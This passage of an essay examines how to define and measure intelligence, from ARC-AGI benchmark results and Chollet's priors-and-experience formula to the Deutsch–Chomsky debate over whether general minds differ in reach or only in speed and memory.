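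| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 beats both OpenAI models in the first column and loses to both in the second. The gaps in the second column are small, but the choice of set-up still changes which model wins.

Preserving the reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra more than increasing its reasoning effort did. It scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent without the adapter at maximum effort.

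The adapter score seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because human players keep their thoughts between moves and we don't regard a person's working memory as a tool. The standard set-up is more like testing someone with amnesia who has to rely on a notebook. Deciding what to write down is a skill, but the human players didn't need it. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models with one another because it gives them all the same interface. But the same conditions can still suit one model better than another, and OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

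What we count as part of the agent matters even more when measuring learning than when measuring skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 without training its weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) on the test games. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. One version scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent learned a great deal about those games if we count its files and the text it is working with as part of it, but nothing if we count only its weights.

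The definition suggests that we can draw the boundary wherever we like, as long as we count everything relevant that the agent starts with as priors and credit it with whatever it makes during the test. In one experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to navigate, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. By this rule, those programs are skills the agent acquired, whereas a maze solver supplied by its developers would count as a prior. The model still had an advantage over the human testers, who could not run code, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

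### Counting what an agent starts with

The hardest part of applying the definition is measuring priors. Chollet concedes that measuring them fully is usually impractical, and recommends comparing only agents whose priors are similar. He also wrote in 2019 that a test based on core knowledge shouldn't be used on systems with more extensive priors. ARC is such a test, and today's language models have read about puzzles, games and programming, so testing them on ARC breaks this rule.

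The excess may be smaller than it looks, because only relevant information counts. What a model knows about contract law hardly helps it with coloured grids. But developers have learned a lot about the tests. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two 2026 contests. Developers know what kind of tasks to expect, even though the individual tasks in the private sets stay secret.

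A score is a poor measure of intelligence without the rest of the formula. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, and it scored 44 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5 per cent on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about 2.2 times as much. If generalization difficulty were the same for both, and Fable had more than 2.2 times as much relevant information, the small model would be the more intelligent at these puzzles. It seems likely that Fable had that much more information, but nobody has measured it.

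Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* searches for rules using pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, without a neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. The program is cheap and needs very little experience, but how intelligent it is depends on how much of each solution its designers had already built in.

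The definition also treats some built-in advantages as part of intelligence. A learner's inborn ways of turning experience into skill don't count as priors, because they are what we are trying to measure. Yet Chollet admits that the line between priors and ways of learning is subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation could be knowledge about space or a specialized way of learning about it, and it lowers a person's score only if we count it as knowledge.

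Evolution raises a similar problem because human brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so humans may only seem to learn from very little. Chollet answers that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a long time. Humans also share most of their core knowledge with other primates, so they probably start with little knowledge that is unique to humans.

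This is a good argument that humans have modest priors. But it covers only the knowledge that evolution left behind, not the trial and error that produced it. We could treat an AI model's training in the same way, by counting only the knowledge it leaves in the model. Suppose a model received all the information relevant to a task five times over in training, and ended up with 60 per cent of the solution. Its experience is 5 if we start measuring before training, but if we start afterwards, it has priors of 0.6 and its score could be about eight times as high.

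We would have to count everything that went into human and artificial minds if we wanted to compare how efficiently evolution and engineers produce them. But to compare the minds themselves, it seems fairer to start measuring when the test begins. This leaves an adult's years of schooling uncounted too, which is why the ARC tasks try to make schooling useless.

### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues considered the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. They argued that inefficient learning doesn't show a lack of intelligence, using their example of a chess master who learned slowly but plays as well as one who learned in a single year. In the Daily Nous comments, Elisa Freschi replied that this doesn't address the scale of the difference, since infants learn a language from a tiny fraction of what a model reads.

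The two masters have the same *skill*. But if we needed one of them to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, we would have reason to choose the one who mastered chess in a year, though not a very strong one, because that player may have practised ten times as many hours each week or had a better teacher.

The objection is stronger if the slow master was ill for most of the ten years and both players now learn everything equally fast. It would be strange to call one of them less intelligent because of a childhood illness. A definition based on learning can avoid this result if it refers to how well an agent would learn from now on and treats past learning only as evidence of that.

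It is harder to explain why learning should be the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. A scientist who could no longer form lasting memories might still learn quickly enough to solve new problems brilliantly in an afternoon. We would probably still call this person highly intelligent, even though they would score near zero on a test of learning over a year. ARC-AGI can't detect this weakness, because it tests how well an agent learns each new task, not what it retains months later.

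### Uneven learners

The scientist learns at one rate over an afternoon and at another over several years. An agent may also learn some subjects faster than others. Suppose two systems, J and L, have the same negligible priors and need the following hours of practice to reach a fixed standard.

| | New language | New board game | Average hours per skill | Average skills per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
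| System J | 10 | 1,000 | 505 | 50.5 |
| System L | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

L needs about a fifth as much practice as J on average, but J's average learning rate is about five times L's. If an hour provides the same amount of experience in every case, Chollet's formula ranks J first because it averages rates. But Chollet's practical advice is to give first place to the agent that needs the least experience "in the average case", which most naturally means L.

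The example also casts doubt on a claim in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts Chollet's definition and infers that a more intelligent agent must also be more general, because it can apply its intelligence to a broader range of skills. J scores higher on the formula, but only L can pick up either skill in a few weeks.

Measuring learning rates therefore reduces the effect of training on a comparison, but it replaces a profile of skills with a profile of learning rates. Unless one agent learns every task faster, comparing agents requires weights, which the formula includes as the value ω of each task. Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, for example, we would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life.

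Wang recommends testing learning on diverse tasks and has criticized the original ARC puzzles for being entirely visual. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are broader, but ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of AGI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

A fast learner may also stop improving early. Chollet calls the highest skill an agent can reach on a task its *potential*, and treats this as separate from its intelligence. A slow learner could therefore eventually learn things that a faster one never will, unless all general learners can eventually reach the same knowledge.

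## Whether general intelligences differ in reach or only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that all general learners have the same *reach*, the range of things they could come to understand with enough time and help. In his view, a mind either can create explanations or can't, and one that can is able to understand anything that any other mind understands. A human, an alien and a future AI might then differ in speed, memory and what they know, but not in reach.

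### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls such minds *universal explainers*, a term from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He draws partly on the universal machines that Alan Turing described in 1936, which can imitate any other computer using only a few simple operations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that human brains can perform the necessary operations. He concludes that they can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, except where they lack speed or memory, and that technology can make up for both. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he bases this argument on the physical claim that a program could in principle imitate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like.

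Deutsch compares the threshold to the invention of the alphabet. A script with one picture per word can't spell a new word, while an alphabet can spell every word in the language, including those nobody has coined yet. A better alphabet might be quicker to write, but it couldn't spell any more words.

Universal computation isn't enough to make a mind, since a laptop is a universal computer and can't explain anything. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, points out that Deutsch distinguishes the two. Deutsch thinks a laptop lacks the right program, one that guesses explanations and then criticizes its guesses. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that anything that thinks must create knowledge this way. Chess programs developed in the opposite direction, as their makers improved them by narrowing the moves they consider. A true general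 intelligence could aim for the most interesting position instead of a win, invent a new game, or refuse to play.

Deutsch also argues that it makes no sense to suppose that only superhumans could explain some part of the world. If we lack only speed or memory, he says, computers can help us, as pencil and paper always have. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If no such aid would help, he thinks the supposition amounts to believing in the supernatural, as people did with the Greek gods.

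Deutsch moves too quickly from "humans can't explain it" to "it has no explanation". A dog can't understand where tin cans come from, but tin cans aren't supernatural. Deutsch would answer that dogs are below the threshold and we are above it, so his argument depends on there being only one threshold. The universality of computers shows that a brain could run any program, given enough memory. It doesn't show that the program the brain already runs can arrive at every explanation, so it doesn't establish that there is only one threshold.

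If Deutsch is right, any extra capability that one general intelligence has over another is due to speed, memory or knowledge. He also thinks a mind may have achieved far less than its reach allows. Our ancestors made little progress for hundreds of thousands of years after they became able to create explanations, and he blames cultures that trained children never to deviate from tradition. His view is therefore hard to refute by pointing to what people have so far failed to understand.

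### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the questions we can't yet answer into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they aren't. *Cognitive Capacity* describes his favourite example, a maze in which the right path turns at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn very complicated mazes but not this one, so it is a mystery for them, though an easy problem for us. Since humans are also animals with a particular kind of brain, we presumably have limits of our own.

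Chomsky attributes our success in science to an inborn *science-forming capacity*, which leads us to consider only a few of the countless theories that would fit the evidence. Without such restrictions, we would never find a good theory among the bad ones. But if the true theory isn't among those we are built to consider, the same restrictions will keep us from finding it. Chomsky imagines Martians whose science-forming capacity differs from ours. They might find some of our mysteries easy but be unable to grasp things we teach in school.

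Limits of this kind are compatible with endless creativity. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, credits Descartes with recognizing that ordinary language is "innovative without bounds". People can produce new thoughts forever and still never have certain thoughts, just as there are infinitely many even numbers and none of them is odd.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in 1989 by calling a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to understand that theory. He wrote that "representational power is not all or nothing", which Deutsch denies. McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, and that we can't grasp that property. If this is possible, Deutsch is wrong to treat limits on human understanding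 as an appeal to the supernatural.

In "Too hard for our kind of mind", a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor wrote that either we aren't smart enough to understand consciousness or we are "smart in the wrong way". He added that these might be the same thing, but they differ when we rank minds by reach. A mind that understood everything we do and consciousness as well would have greater reach than ours. Chomsky's Martians, who understand some things that we can't and fail to understand others that we can, would rank neither above nor below us.

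### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together achieve far more than any existing group. A *quality superintelligence*, described earlier, would surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees.

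Deutsch can accept the first two, but has to explain any case of the third as extra speed, memory or knowledge. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't settle whether he is right. A million very fast chimpanzees would presumably never discover calculus, but Deutsch agrees with that, because he thinks chimpanzees can't create explanations at all. We would need an example of two minds that can both create explanations but differ in quality.

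Bostrom brings the two sides closer by separating *direct* from *indirect* reach. Each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so each could indirectly achieve anything the others could, but they differ in what they can do themselves. Indirect reach seems a poor measure of intelligence, because humans would share the indirect reach of any mind they can build, and we don't usually credit parents with understanding whatever their children understand.

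### Running a cleverer mind by hand

If brains can run any program, a person could apparently match a superior mind by working through its program with pen and paper. But if the program does a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word it produces, and the person takes ten seconds per step, writing one word would take about 317,000 years.

A person who runs another mind's program by hand, with a pen, might not understand the result even with unlimited time. In the Daily Nous comments, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have extended his idea of universality from computation to intelligence. If intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, speed is presumably part of it, and a universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates. Easwaran adds that the intelligence may be in the code of the imitated machine. The person would then be hardware for someone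 else's mind, and could produce a brilliant proof without following it.

A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* explains that after Einstein had written out a calculation in pencil, the important points ended up in his head and he could reason further with them. By contrast, the commenter could have learned every step of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea what the steps were for and couldn't have worked them out again after forgetting them.

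Deutsch could reply that kindergarteners grow up, and that a person given more memory and speed would understand the proof too. The commenter accepts this if the new hardware merges with the brain so gradually that it becomes part of the person's mind. But if we allow such help, we could also add enough brain tissue to a rat for it to learn the prime-number maze, and the rat's reach would be as great as ours. To say anything about a mind's reach, we have to exclude help that replaces the mind with a better one. It isn't obvious whether a large increase in working memory does that.

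Universality is also too common to make two minds equal. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those in a brain. He counts the weather among these systems and is willing to call it an alien intelligence. Most people would conclude that intelligence requires more than sophisticated computation. Deutsch can agree, because storms don't explain anything, but this again makes intelligence depend more on the program than on the computer.

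### When slowness puts an answer out of reach

A difference in speed can become a difference in reach when time is limited. Suppose a door opens only when 60 switches are in the right positions, and 60 clues together determine those positions. Each clue specifies whether an odd or even number of switches in some group are on. A machine that ignores the clues and tests a billion settings a second may need 2⁶⁰ tests, which would take about 36.5 years.

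Someone who uses the clues can do much better. If an odd number of switches A and B are on, and an even number of B and C, then an odd number of A and C must be on. Combining clues in this way removes one switch after another, until each clue is about a single switch. This takes at most 60 × 59 = 3,540 combinations. At one a minute, a person would finish within 59 hours.

| Switches | Testing every setting, a billion a second | Combining clues, one a minute |
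|---|---|---|
| 60 | up to 36.5 years | up to 59 hours |
| 100 | up to 40 trillion years | up to 165 hours |

If the machine ran a million times faster, it could deal with only 20 more switches in the same time. A slow mind with a good method can therefore solve problems that a fast mind without that method never will.

Deutsch would call the method a piece of knowledge that anyone could teach the machine's owner in an afternoon. That seems right, but someone had to find the method first. If one mind regularly finds such shortcuts and another doesn't, the second will keep falling behind unless the first agrees to share them.

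Speed matters more for work that has no shortcut but doesn't grow so explosively. The fast mind that fits 2,700 years of thinking into a day could finish an argument that no human would live long enough to complete. Humans could pass the work down through generations, but each new person would have to learn the earlier work before adding to it. Memory can impose a similar limit. Notes are a good substitute for memory if we can understand an idea one part at a time, but not if we have to hold all the parts in mind at once. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion concludes that limits of quantity become limits of quality, and that there is no jump to universality because "there is no jump to infinity".

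### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers argued in December 2025 about how general human intelligence is. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans are highly specialized and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which we play badly because we can't search enough moves or remember enough positions.

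Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but he said brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Although people play chess badly, he found it more striking that they invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

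LeCun's chess example supports his case less than it seems to. He says people are bad at chess because they lack speed and memory, and Deutsch allows for differences in both. A computer beats the world champion without understanding anything about chess that a person couldn't learn.

LeCun developed his position with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, since they think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains were, people with finite time, memory and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

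The 60 switches show how small the sliver is. A rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no for every setting takes 2⁶⁰ bits to store, or about 144 million gigabytes. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, each would have to store more than 11,000 bits to hold this one rule. But nearly all such rules are random lists with no pattern, so there is nothing in them to understand. Like the secret string of 256 bits, they are a poor test of intelligence. No physical mind could store more than a negligible share of them, so we can't find out whether one mind has more reach than another by counting them. We would need to know whether there is anything with a pattern that we cannot grasp.

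Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system with limited energy performs better when it uses that energy on fewer tasks. For example, they say the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. They allow one exception, a generalist with specialized parts. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because they could describe any successful generalist that way.

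Goldfeder and colleagues would measure intelligence by how quickly an agent learns new skills. Their goal is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. LeCun later said that real intelligence appears when an agent solves problems without prior training, not in its accumulated knowledge or skills, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. For LeCun, then, the more intelligent of two agents is the one that adapts faster to tasks worth doing. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't define which tasks are worth doing, so it remains hard to rank two agents when each adapts faster to different tasks.

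Hassabis didn't offer a rule for ranking agents. If we judged them only by what they could learn with unlimited time, memory and data, all approximate Turing machines would tie. His admiration for the invention of chess suggests that he would rank agents by what they create with limited resources. He and LeCun might therefore agree about which of two machines is more intelligent but disagree about whether to call either one general.

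### Observations that could tell the views apart

Rats fail at the prime-number maze even though its rule is short and they can learn mazes that seem more complicated. This is better evidence of a limit on their reach than failure at a very long maze would be. We could look for the same pattern in people. If Deutsch is right, the time people need to understand something should depend mainly on how long the explanation is and how much they have to learn first. If Chomsky and McGinn are right, people should be unable to understand some short explanations, however long they study and whatever notes they keep, even though they can master much longer ones.

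To run this test, we need a teacher who understands something that people don't. The AI proofs of 2026 come closest. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the...* (Landymore, 2026) reported in late September that experts were still working through OpenAI's nearly incomprehensible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the AI model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) says he announced the result in four pages and published the formal proof as 17 million lines of computer code. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

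These difficulties are not yet evidence of closure. A few weeks or months is a short time for a hard proof, and formal code spells out details that a mathematician would skip. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have failed to do this. Deutsch's view will look stronger if mathematicians eventually extract a short explanation that they can teach to students. It would look weaker if they failed for decades, even with patient AI tutors, while AI systems kept using the same ideas to prove new theorems. That continued use matters because a system might find a proof by enormous search without understanding it either, and then there would be no insight for people to miss.

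Deutsch has endorsed a related test. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* and The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describe his exchange with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out *quantum gravity*, the missing theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics. Deutsch agreed that the model would be generally intelligent if it could also explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Passing this test would show that the model had crossed his threshold, but not whether there is a higher one. To find that out, we would also have to see whether physicists could learn the theory from the model.

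People may be bad judges of their own limits. David Wolpert, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorem, suspects that his dog can't imagine that the can its food comes in is made from processed rocks, and he wonders which ideas people can't even conceive of. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he works, he has suggested that we might get past such limits by meeting aliens or building a computer to investigate what we can't comprehend.

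Researchers could also run the experiment without humans. They could build two AI systems on very different principles and have each try to teach the other everything it discovers, giving the pupil as much extra time and memory as it needs. If each eventually learned everything the other had to teach, that would support Deutsch's view, at least for minds of those two kinds. But if each kept failing at short lessons that the other found easy, they would be like us and Chomsky's Martians, and giving them extra speed would not show which was more intelligent.
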